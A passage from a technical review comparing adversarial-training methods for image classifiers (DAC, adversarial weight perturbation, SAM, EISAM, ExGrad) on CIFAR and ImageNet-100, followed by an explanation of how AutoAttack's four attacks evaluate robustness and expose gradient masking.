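The published version renames EDAC to DAC and drops the extra-gradient rationale and the min-max references. It explains the method entirely by the benefit of training on less certain examples. Zhang and colleagues call the method a "Two-step Optimization" in their slides for a 2025 conference. The CIFAR-10 accuracies in the main comparison didn't change, so the evidence for DAC doesn't depend on the extra-gradient interpretation.

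### A theorem for a linear classifier

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues supported their hypothesis with intuition and experiments, leaving theoretical analysis to future work. The published version adds a theorem about a single training step of a linear classifier.

Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and one robust feature x₁ that equals y with probability p, where p is above one half. It also has d non-robust features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a small mean yμ and variance 1. The attacker shifts those means to y(μ − ε) and leaves x₁ alone. The classifier predicts the sign of

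$$x_1+\frac{x_2+\dots+x_{d+1}}{w}$$

so a larger w means that it relies more on the robust feature.

The theorem covers training attacks with ε between μ − w/d and μ. As ε rises within this range, adversarial certainty falls. If the trainer takes one gradient step on w to raise accuracy on the attacked examples, a larger ε also makes the classifier more robust to test attacks with strengths between μ and 2μ.

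With p = 0.7, d = 100, μ = 0.1 and w = 10, the classifier is 83.4% accurate without an attack, and a gradient step lowers w because the many non-robust features are useful. Under an attack with ε = 0.1, accuracy is 63.7% and a gradient step raises w, because the non-robust features now average zero and only x₁ is informative. Raising w helps against the stronger test attacks, which make the non-robust features point to the wrong label.

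This result supports DAC less than it seems to. The theorem lowers certainty by strengthening the attack, whereas DAC changes the weights and keeps the attack's limit fixed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that this setting has no need to search for new weights. The theorem also replaces the variance of the logits with a different quantity, which depends only on the classifier's accuracy R on the attacked examples:

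$$\mathrm{AC}=\tfrac18\,(2R^2-2R+1)$$

For R above one half, this quantity falls whenever accuracy falls, and in the example it drops from 0.090 to 0.067. So "less certain" examples are just examples that the classifier gets wrong more often. The theorem shows that training on a stronger attack better prepares the classifier for a very strong one. An extension lets the attacker shift the robust feature too, if w is large enough, but it still varies the attack and covers only one step.

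Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10 when they varied the training limit for DAC and tested every network at 8/255. The best checkpoint's robust accuracy was 45.5% after training at 4/255, 52.2% at 8/255 and 53.3% at 12/255. All these runs used DAC, so they show the effect of a stronger training attack and not of the certainty step.

### How far certainty should fall

If certainty fell to zero, all logits would be equal and the network couldn't classify anything, so the certainty step must have a limit. To find it, Zhang and colleagues trained the PGD-trained network from their first observation for one more epoch with DAC, repeating this with certainty step sizes from 0.1 to 2.0. Larger steps always gave lower certainty on the training examples, but robust test accuracy rose only up to a step size of about 1.3 and then fell.

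They interpret the turning point as the edge of the region in which lower certainty is useful. But they can locate that edge only by measuring where robustness starts to fall, so this interpretation doesn't help in choosing the step size in advance. The best step size could also differ over a full training run, where the effects of many certainty steps add up.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether DAC lowers certainty at different stages of training. Every 20 epochs, they trained two copies of the current network for one more epoch, one with DAC and one without. The copy trained with DAC was less certain about adversarial examples, whether the underlying method was PGD training, TRADES or MART. This experiment can't show that lower certainty causes any gain in robustness, because DAC also changes the network in other ways.

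### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained two residual networks: the mid-sized PreActResNet-18, which Kim and Seo also used, and the much larger WideResNet-34. Both were trained for 200 epochs with a 10-step attack at ε = 8/255. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Network | Training method | Best checkpoint | Best, with DAC | Last checkpoint | Last, with DAC |
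|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | PGD | 45.71% | 48.20% | 39.66% | 42.78% |
| PreActResNet-18 | TRADES | 48.06% | 48.96% | 44.99% | 46.40% |
| PreActResNet-18 | MART | 46.01% | 47.69% | 44.68% | 47.24% |
| WideResNet-34 | PGD | 51.94% | 53.33% | 45.84% | 49.75% |
| WideResNet-34 | TRADES | 51.31% | 52.42% | 46.53% | 50.50% |
| WideResNet-34 | MART | 48.00% | 49.92% | 44.89% | 47.65% |

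DAC raised robust accuracy in every row, by 0.9 to 2.5 points at the best checkpoint and by 1.4 to 4.0 points at the last. The gains would be larger at the end of training if DAC counteracts robust overfitting, as they were here.

Substantial overfitting remains with DAC, however. Between its best and last checkpoints, the smaller network loses 6.1 points with plain PGD training and 5.4 with DAC. The larger network improves more, from a loss of 6.1 points to 3.6. In five of the six rows, all except MART on the smaller network, the last checkpoint with DAC is less robust than the best checkpoint without it. Early stopping would therefore usually help more than adding DAC and training to the end. It also saves computation, while DAC nearly doubles it. The best checkpoints with DAC are the most robust overall, so combining the two methods is useful.

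The gains generally came without a loss of accuracy on clean images. For PGD training on the smaller network, clean accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 82.68% to 83.55%. On the larger network, it fell from 85.86% to 85.10% at the best checkpoint, although the preprint states that clean accuracy improved in all cases.

The smaller network's baseline reached only 49.23% accuracy under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint. DAC raised this to 52.20%, which is still below the 53.3% that Rice and colleagues reported for plain PGD training under a different attack. Some of DAC's gain might therefore disappear with a better-tuned baseline.

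On CIFAR-100, adding DAC to PGD training raised the best checkpoint's accuracy under AutoAttack from 23.45% to 23.95% on the smaller network and from 25.46% to 27.08% on the larger one. The smaller network's half-point gain is hard to distinguish from chance. Under PGD-20, its best checkpoint was slightly less robust with DAC (27.73%) than without it (27.80%).

Zhang and colleagues also trained the smaller network with an ℓ2 limit of 128/255. Under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, DAC raised the best checkpoint's accuracy from 66.02% to 69.10% and the last checkpoint's from 65.18% to 67.37%. The gap between the two widened from 0.8 to 1.7 points, and on CIFAR-100 it widened from 3.6 to 4.4 points. In these runs DAC made the network more robust without reducing robust overfitting, which doesn't fit the explanation that it works by preventing late overconfidence.

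Zhang and colleagues also combined DAC with two other methods, adversarial weight perturbation and consistency regularisation, which encourages similar predictions on different altered versions of an image. Adding DAC raised AutoAttack accuracy in all 12 comparisons on CIFAR-10, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. The other two methods lowered certainty even without DAC, which might explain why adding it usually brought smaller gains than it did for PGD training.

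A t-test on these results gave t = 2.141, just above the 2.074 that Zhang and colleagues required for significance. But the test treats the 12 scores in each group as independent, even though they include the best and last checkpoints of the same training runs, so the consistent direction of the changes is more informative than the test.

### Replacing the extra step with a penalty

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding adversarial certainty to the robust loss as a penalty and taking a single gradient step. This version, called DAC_Reg, needs only one attack per batch, so it takes about half as many passes as DAC. Comparing it with DAC tests whether the separate step matters or whether lowering certainty by any method is enough. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy with PGD training as the underlying method.

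| Dataset | Network | Checkpoint | PGD training | With DAC | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | best | 45.71% | 48.20% | 47.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | last | 39.66% | 42.78% | 42.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34 | best | 51.94% | 53.33% | 44.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34 | last | 45.84% | 49.75% | 44.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | best | 23.45% | 23.95% | 23.40% |
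| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | last | 18.52% | 19.09% | 19.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34 | best | 25.46% | 27.08% | 26.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34 | last | 22.76% | 23.66% | 22.68% |

On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, the penalty achieves about half of DAC's gain at the best checkpoint and almost 90% of it at the last. At the last checkpoint, it does slightly better than DAC on CIFAR-100 with the same network and also scores higher on SVHN with both networks. Under PGD-20, it scores 28.86% at the smaller network's best CIFAR-100 checkpoint, compared with 27.73% for DAC. When the underlying method is TRADES, the penalty scores 53.33% under PGD-20 at the best CIFAR-10 checkpoint, compared with 52.90% for DAC, but DAC is slightly ahead under AutoAttack.

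The clearest evidence for the separate step comes from the larger network on CIFAR-10, where the best checkpoint trained with the penalty was almost seven points less robust than the one from plain PGD training and had a clean accuracy of only 76.89%. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues linked such failures to the limit cycles that extra-gradient methods are supposed to avoid. But they show no evidence of actual cycling, and a penalty weight that is too large for this network could produce the same result. If cycles were a general problem for the penalty version, there would probably be more failures in the other settings.

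Apart from that failure, DAC beats the penalty by only 0.4 to 1.2 points at the best checkpoint under AutoAttack, across both CIFAR datasets and SVHN. This small gap fits the approximation above, in which DAC and the penalty differ only by a term proportional to both step sizes. DAC also benefits from a second attack after the weights have changed. Zhang and colleagues see a penalty as a promising way to reduce computation, if someone can make it stable.

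### Using DAC only late in training

Zhang and colleagues also tried to save computation by starting with plain PGD training and switching to DAC at epoch 101 or 151, just after the first or second cut in the learning rate. The table gives PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network. The times are estimates for 200 epochs, based on 80 seconds per epoch of PGD training and 143 seconds per epoch of DAC.

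| DAC starts | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Estimated training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 49.23% | 41.51% | 4.4 hours |
| epoch 151 | 49.85% | 45.68% | 5.3 hours |
| epoch 101 | 50.49% | 45.84% | 6.2 hours |
| epoch 1 | 52.20% | 45.55% | 7.9 hours |

For the last checkpoint, using DAC in only the final 50 epochs works as well as using it throughout, and adds about 20% to the training time instead of 79%. For the best checkpoint, most of the benefit requires starting earlier. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a limitation, because waiting for robust overfitting to appear before switching DAC on loses part of the gain.

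The pattern also complicates their explanation. If DAC only countered overconfidence that builds up after the learning rate drops, starting it at epoch 101 should work almost as well as starting it at epoch 1. The 1.7-point difference at the best checkpoint suggests that DAC also helps during the first 100 epochs, before robust overfitting begins.

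## Other methods that take gradients at shifted weights

DAC moves the weights to make the model less certain and then computes the loss gradient at the shifted weights. Other training methods do this too, but they shift the weights for different reasons. The best known is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang proposed in 2020. Its trial step moves the weights to raise the loss, whereas an extra-gradient trial step moves them to lower it.

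### Adversarial weight perturbation

One iteration of AWP runs as follows.

1. Attack the images with PGD, using the current weights θ.
2. With the attacked images fixed, find a small change ν to the weights that raises the loss on them.
3. Compute the loss gradient with respect to the weights at θ + ν.
4. Remove ν and apply that gradient to θ.

In effect, AWP adds a second attacker that perturbs the weights instead of the images. It approximates

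$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\nu}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_{\theta+\nu}(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big),\qquad \|\nu_\ell\|_2\le\gamma\|\theta_\ell\|_2\ \text{ for each layer }\ell$$

Ye and colleagues, who use AWP as a baseline for ExGrad, set γ to 0.01, so each layer's weights can shift by at most 1% of their length. A relative limit makes sense because doubling the weights and biases of one ReLU layer and halving the next layer's weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Under a fixed limit, this kind of rescaling would change how sensitive the network appears to be.

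The aim of AWP is to find a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Suppose the training loss has two valleys. At distance d from the bottom, the loss is 50d² in the first valley and 0.1 + 0.5d² in the second. Ordinary training minimizes the loss itself, which is lowest at the bottom of the first valley, where it is 0. AWP minimizes the worst loss after a small shift in the weights. If the weights can shift by up to 0.1, the worst loss around the bottom is 0.5 in the first valley and 0.105 in the second, so the second is the better solution under AWP. This may help on new images, because the test loss has a slightly different shape from the training loss. If its minimum lies 0.1 away from the training minimum, the mismatch raises the test loss by 0.5 in the steep valley and 0.005 in the flat one.

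AWP adds little computation to PGD training. An iteration takes 12 passes when step 2 uses a single gradient, compared with 11 for PGD training. Ye and colleagues measured 52 seconds per epoch for AWP and 44 for PGD training. They also found that AWP greatly reduced robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.12% to 51.07% on a smaller wide residual network (WRN-28-4) and from 51.84% to 53.51% on a larger one (WRN-34-10).

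### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to ordinary training on clean images. It moves the weights a fixed distance ρ up the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and applies it from the original weights:

$$\theta' = \theta-\eta\,\nabla L\Big(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}\Big)$$

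This takes two passes per iteration instead of one.

An example with a single weight and loss hθ²/2 shows how SAM avoids steep valleys. The uphill step still has length ρ near the minimum, so the next gradient does not shrink to zero. The weight ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum, at a distance of ρηh/(2 − ηh) from it. This distance is ρ in a steep valley with ηh = 1, but only 0.005ρ in a flat one with ηh = 0.01. SAM therefore keeps pushing the weights away from the bottom of a steep valley, which makes it easier for them to leave.

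Flatness does not fully explain why networks do well on new data. Some sharp minima also generalise well, and researchers still dispute how much flatness matters.

### Comparison with the extra-gradient step

| Method | Direction of the trial step | Objective | Start of the real update | New attack after the trial step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-gradient | down the loss for the weights, up for the perturbations | a saddle point | original point | yes, one new gradient for the perturbations |
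| AWP | up the adversarial loss | a flat minimum of the adversarial loss | original weights | no |
| SAM | up the ordinary loss | a flat minimum of the ordinary loss | original weights | no attack at all |
| DAC (EDAC) | down adversarial certainty | low loss on less certain adversarial examples | shifted weights | yes, a full attack |

AWP and SAM are closer in form to the extra-gradient method than DAC is, because they return to the original weights and use the same loss for both gradients. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues present DAC's two steps as a general recipe whose first step can improve any chosen property of the model. AWP doesn't fit that recipe, because its first step is designed to make the model worse and is then undone.

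The direction of the trial step has a large effect on the update. On the quadratic loss hθ²/2 with ηh = 0.5, an extra-gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a plain gradient step. An uphill trial step of the same length gives a factor of 0.25, because the gradient is larger at the shifted weights.

The same contrast holds for any smooth loss when the perturbations stay fixed. For a small trial step of size ρ,

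$$\nabla L(\theta\pm\rho\nabla L)\ \approx\ \nabla\Big(L\pm\frac{\rho}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2\Big)$$

An uphill trial step adds a penalty on large gradients, which favours flat regions, while a downhill step subtracts that penalty and so slightly favours steep ones. SAM's trial step has a fixed length, so its penalty is ρ‖∇L‖. In a min-max game, extra-gradient's downhill step can still help by countering the players' rotation. But PGD training is close to minimisation, and AWP's success there suggests that a trial step for the weights should go uphill.

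### Adding DAC to AWP

Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods by taking the certainty step first, attacking the images again using the less certain model, and then running AWP on the new adversarial examples. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18.

| Underlying method | Best, AWP alone | Best, AWP with DAC | Last, AWP alone | Last, AWP with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
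| PGD training | 49.33% | 49.96% | 48.75% | 49.80% |
| TRADES | 49.92% | 50.63% | 49.54% | 50.51% |
| MART | 47.01% | 47.73% | 46.53% | 47.47% |

With PGD training, DAC adds 0.63 points at the best checkpoint. The standard deviations over repeated runs were 0.27 for AWP alone and 0.20 for the combination, so the gain is small, though it appears in every row. The certainty step also needs its own attack and gradient, which raises the number of passes per iteration from 12 to 23.

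Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gain to AWP already lowering adversarial certainty, which leaves less for DAC to reduce. This is plausible, but lower certainty could also be a by-product of AWP's effect on robust overfitting. In that case, the gains from any two methods that reduce overfitting would overlap in the same way.

AWP also does better than DAC when each is used alone with PGD training. AWP reaches 49.33% at the best checkpoint and 48.75% at the last, compared with 48.20% and 42.78% for DAC. If lower certainty were the main route to robustness, we would expect DAC, which targets certainty directly, to do at least as well as AWP.

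### EISAM

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Extragradient for Effective Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Deep Learning*, brought a look-ahead step to SAM. Their optimiser, EISAM, appeared in July 2026. With g = ∇L(θ), one iteration is

$$y=\theta-s\,g,\qquad \theta'=y-\eta\,\nabla L\Big(y+\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big)$$

EISAM first steps down the loss to y, then steps up from y to the point where it computes the second gradient. It reuses the first gradient, g, for the uphill direction instead of computing a new one at y, so it needs two gradients per iteration, like SAM.

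EISAM's real update starts from y, whereas the extra-gradient method would return to θ. EISAM reduces to two ordinary gradient steps on the same batch if ρ is zero, and to SAM if s is zero.

The downhill and uphill steps lie along the same line and partly cancel, so EISAM takes its second gradient at a distance ρ − s‖g‖ up the gradient from θ. EISAM is therefore SAM with a slightly smaller radius, plus an ordinary gradient step of size s. For example, if ρ = 0.1, s = 0.001 and the gradient has length 1, the radius becomes 0.099. Most of the image experiments used an s of 0.001 or 0.005 and an initial learning rate between 0.01 and 0.1, so the extra step was usually a small part of the update early in training.

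Fu and colleagues compared EISAM with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SAM and several SAM variants. The table shows accuracy on clean test images, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Network | SGD | SAM | EISAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.86% | 97.30% | 97.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.31% | 85.23% | 85.85% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 77.09% | 77.81% | 78.01% |

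Across five networks, EISAM beat SAM by 0.1 to 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.3 to 0.8 on CIFAR-100. Part of this gain could come from tuning, since two values of s were tested on these datasets for every setting tested for SAM. In object detection, EISAM raised average precision over SAM only slightly, from 27.53 to 27.65 on one benchmark and from 11.74 to 11.76 on another. The gain was larger on a set of yes/no reading questions, where accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.6%, although three other SAM variants were within half a point of EISAM.

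The evidence that EISAM finds flatter minima is mixed. Fu and colleagues tracked the largest curvature of the loss while training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. On the training set, SAM reached a flatter region than EISAM, with a lowest value of 50 compared with 77. EISAM's lowest value on the test set was 315, compared with 798 for SGD and 979 for SAM.

Their theory doesn't support the look-ahead step either. They conclude that the step tightens their bound on the generalisation error for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least μ in every direction, but the bound's leading term is proportional to 1/(1 − sμ)², which grows with s. For sμ = 0.1, that term is 23% larger than without the step.

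None of the EISAM experiments tests models on adversarial inputs, so they provide no evidence about adversarial robustness. When Fu and colleagues call the optimiser robust, they mostly mean that its results depend less on the choice of ρ.

### ExGrad

ExGrad (extrapolative gradient recomposition), which Ye and colleagues published in October 2026, trains on attacked images. It combines three gradients and chooses their coefficients separately for each batch.

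1. Attack the images with PGD and find the AWP weight perturbation ν.
2. Compute three loss gradients: on clean images at θ, on attacked images at θ, and on attacked images at θ + ν.
3. Remove ν. For each gradient, take a small trial step down it from θ, measure how the margins of the attacked images change, and return to θ. The margin here is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.
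4. Choose the coefficients that the measurements predict will most improve the margins.
5. Combine the three gradients and update θ once.

ExGrad isn't an extra-gradient method, because it computes no gradient at the points its trial steps reach in step 3. It only runs the network forward there to measure margins. The trial steps do resemble extra-gradient steps, since they go down a gradient from θ and the method then discards them.

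The combined gradient is

$$g_\beta=\beta_{\text{clean}}\,g_{\text{clean}}+\beta_{\text{adv}}\,g_{\text{adv}}+\beta_{\text{awp}}\,g_{\text{awp}},\qquad \sum_i\beta_i=1,\quad \|\beta\|_2\le R$$

To choose β, ExGrad assumes that each trial step's effect scales with its coefficient and that the effects add up. It divides each predicted margin by the spread of that image's logits and maximises the average of log σ(margin), where σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). Images with small or negative margins therefore have the most influence. The problem is concave and has only three variables, so a simple solver can find the best coefficients.

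Coefficients can be negative. Suppose a trial step along the clean gradient raises an image's margin by 0.01, one along the adversarial gradient by 0.03 and one along the AWP gradient by 0.04. The predicted gain is 0.027 with equal coefficients of 1/3, and 0.043 with coefficients of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Subtracting the clean gradient increases the predicted gain even though that gradient raises the margin, because the coefficients must sum to 1 and a negative one allows the other two to be larger.

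The radius R limits how much of the clean gradient ExGrad can subtract. Under the two constraints, the lowest possible clean coefficient is −0.12 for R = 0.8, −0.33 for R = 1.0 and −0.53 for R = 1.2. At R = 1.0, the average coefficients at the best checkpoints were −0.326, 0.601 and 0.725. The clean coefficient was almost at its minimum, so in practice R largely determines how much ExGrad subtracts.

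The network usually still learns from clean images, because the adversarial and AWP gradients partly point in the same direction as the clean gradient. Late in training, the combined update opposed the clean gradient in none of the batches at R = 0.8, in 0.9% at R = 1.0 and in 22% at R = 1.2.

### ExGrad's results against AWP

Ye and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs and averaged the results over three runs. ImageNet-100 contains 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The perturbation limit was ε = 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet-100. The PGD rows give accuracy under 20-step attacks on CIFAR and 10-step attacks on ImageNet-100.

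| Dataset and network | Test | PGD training | AWP | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | ExGrad, R = 1.0 | ExGrad, R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-4 | clean | 83.00% | 82.62% | 83.75% | 81.19% | 79.77% |
| | PGD | 53.41% | 56.48% | 56.51% | 58.95% | 59.23% |
| | AutoAttack | 49.12% | 51.07% | 51.25% | 50.71% | 49.96% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | clean | 85.74% | 86.13% | 85.30% | 84.58% | 83.27% |
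| | PGD | 55.21% | 58.52% | 58.97% | 61.77% | 61.21% |
| | AutoAttack | 51.84% | 53.51% | 53.98% | 52.65% | 51.00% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-4 | clean | 53.69% | 53.96% | 57.80% | 54.32% | 50.70% |
| | PGD | 28.82% | 31.28% | 32.71% | 32.99% | 32.49% |
| | AutoAttack | 24.42% | 25.78% | 27.53% | 27.63% | 26.77% |
| ImageNet-100, WRN-28-4 | clean | 75.86% | 73.02% | 73.53% | 71.24% | 69.07% |
| | PGD | 49.31% | 49.09% | 50.81% | 50.61% | 50.04% |
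| | AutoAttack | 44.81% | 43.21% | 45.36% | 45.57% | 44.57% |

The clearest improvement is on CIFAR-100, where ExGrad with R = 0.8 beats AWP by 1.75 points under AutoAttack and 3.84 points on clean images. These gains are several times the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack gains of 0.18 and 0.47 points are too small to distinguish from that variation.

On ImageNet-100, ExGrad beat AWP by 2.15 points under AutoAttack, but AWP was a weak baseline there. It did worse than plain PGD training and varied by more than a point between runs. ExGrad beat PGD training by only 0.55 points, about the size of its own standard deviation.

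A larger radius makes CIFAR-10 models look more robust under PGD but less robust under AutoAttack. On the smaller network, raising R from 0.8 to 1.2 increases PGD-20 accuracy by 2.7 points and lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3, which widens the gap between them from 5.3 to 9.3 points. At R = 1.2, the model scores 2.75 points higher than AWP under PGD-20 but 1.1 points lower under AutoAttack. On the larger network, the two scores also move in opposite directions between R = 0.8 and R = 1.0.

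Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their objective depends on the attack. ExGrad sets its coefficients to improve margins on PGD examples, which doesn't guarantee better margins on the examples that other attacks find. For every method, they also saved the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set. This makes the PGD scores somewhat optimistic, and the saved checkpoint may not be the one that does best under AutoAttack.

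This weakens their main evidence for subtracting the clean gradient. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network with R = 1.0, they fixed the clean coefficient at different values and let ExGrad choose the other two:

| Clean coefficient | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91% | 55.53% |
| 0 | 83.27% | 56.44% |
| −0.1 | 81.81% | 57.12% |
| −0.2 | 81.17% | 57.40% |
| chosen for each batch | 81.19% | 58.95% |

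Subtraction raises PGD-20 accuracy more than removing the clean gradient does. But Ye and colleagues report no AutoAttack scores for these fixed coefficients, and full ExGrad at this radius is slightly less robust than AWP under AutoAttack.

Their other controls also use PGD-20. Removing the AWP gradient, which is taken at uphill-shifted weights, lowers accuracy from 58.95% to 53.37%, about the level of plain PGD training. Removing either of the other two gradients leaves accuracy near AWP's 56.48%, so the AWP gradient is the most important of the three. Using the average coefficients throughout training gives 58.35%, so most of the gain over AWP doesn't require measuring margins for every batch. Skipping those measurements could save training time, since full ExGrad takes 76 seconds per epoch, 1.45 times as long as AWP and 1.72 times as long as PGD training.

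## How AutoAttack measures robustness

On CIFAR-10, increasing ExGrad's radius made networks look more robust under PGD but less robust under AutoAttack. The lower of two attack scores is closer to a network's true robustness, because a successful attack produces an image that the network gets wrong, while a failed attack may have missed one that exists.

### Why PGD scores can mislead

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy as weaknesses. Large steps can jump over a narrow peak in the loss, and small ones may never reach it. When they ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes, the loss tended to level off early, below what a better search could reach. The number of steps is therefore a poor indicator of an attack's strength.

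The problem with cross-entropy is its gradient. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, pᵢ its probability and y the correct class, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, 1 − p_y and the probabilities of the other classes are close to zero, and so is the gradient. The table shows the effect of multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by 10 and by 200, where the first class is correct.

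| Logits | Probability of first class | Probability of second class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 400, 200, 0 | 1 − 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻⁸⁷ |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still work in the second row. But the 32-bit numbers common in deep learning can't represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient in the third row rounds to zero. Its sign is then also zero, and the image doesn't move. The network looks perfectly robust, even though multiplying its logits by 200 hasn't changed any of its predictions.

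Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, so PGD had little effect on it. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much stronger.

Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides its gradients without fixing the underlying weakness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes such a defence as apparently strong. For example, suppose a network first rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But changing a value from 7 to 9 changes the rounded value from 0 to 16. An attacker who may change each value by up to eight levels can change nearly all the rounded values this way.

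In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist to prevent such mistakes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises its advice as trying several kinds of attack, adapting attacks to the defence and checking that they have converged. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow this advice could overestimate robustness. They designed AutoAttack to need no tuning, so that anyone could run the same test on a new defence.

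### The four attacks

**APGD-CE** is PGD with cross-entropy and an automatic step size. The first step size is 2ε, or 16/255, which is the full width of the allowed box. Each move adds 75% of the new gradient step to 25% of the previous move. At certain checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
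- The best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack didn't halve the step size there.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. If only 12 of the 19 steps between the first two checkpoints raised the loss, the success rate is 63% and the attack halves the step size from 16/255 to 8/255. The attack therefore searches broadly at first and gradually concentrates on the most promising area.

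APGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The models' average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD, compared with 54.84% under the PGD version that was most often the strongest of the six. Replacing cross-entropy with the loss described next lowered the average under APGD to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size.

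**Targeted APGD** uses the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Its basic, untargeted form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits 2, 1 and 0, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. For 20, 10 and 0, it is −10/20 = −0.5, and for 400, 200 and 0, it is −200/400 = −0.5. Any positive factor cancels in this way, and so does a constant added to every logit. A network can't weaken this attack just by scaling up its logits.

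The loss is positive only if the prediction is wrong. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second-largest would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would be zero.

The attack aims at one wrong class t at a time, with a slightly different denominator:

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\frac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

Targeted APGD runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. Trying each class helps when the easiest wrong class to reach isn't the one that looks closest at first. On one defence, accuracy was 48.96% under untargeted APGD with five random starts and 37.29% under the targeted version.

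**FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and AutoAttack then checks whether that change is within ε. FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat. Suppose the correct class's logit is 1 higher than the target's, and the absolute values of the gradient of this lead add up to 50. If the approximation were exact, changing every pixel value by 1/50 = 0.02 (about 5.1/255) in the right direction would remove the lead, so the attack would succeed at ε = 8/255. Real boundaries are curved, so FAB repeats the calculation from new points. Scaling the logits changes the lead and its gradient by the same factor, so the estimated distance stays the same.

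**Square** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps a change if the network's output scores show that the image is closer to being misclassified. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 tries per image, compared with 100 iterations for each run of the other attacks. Square is usually weaker than the gradient-based attacks, but zero or misleading gradients don't affect it.

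### An example with 1,000 images

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly both without an attack and after all four. In practice, each attack runs only on the images that are still correct. Here is an invented run:

| Stage | Images tested | New errors | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,000 | 130 | 870 |
| APGD-CE | 870 | 340 | 530 |
| Targeted APGD | 530 | 27 | 503 |
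| FAB | 503 | 2 | 501 |
| Square | 501 | 1 | 500 |

Clean accuracy is 87.0% and robust accuracy is 50.0%. APGD-CE alone would have given 53.0%.

Square may be much stronger than its single new error suggests. Run alone, it might have fooled the network on 290 images, almost all of which the earlier attacks had already removed. Changing the order of the attacks would change which attack is credited with each error, but not the final score if each attack still finds the same errors.

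Combining attacks helps most when they succeed on different images. On one published defence, targeted APGD reduced accuracy to 33.61%, FAB to 31.19%, and all four attacks together to 29.35%.

### What happened to published defences

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was larger than 10 points for 13 models and larger than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from an attack that needed far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

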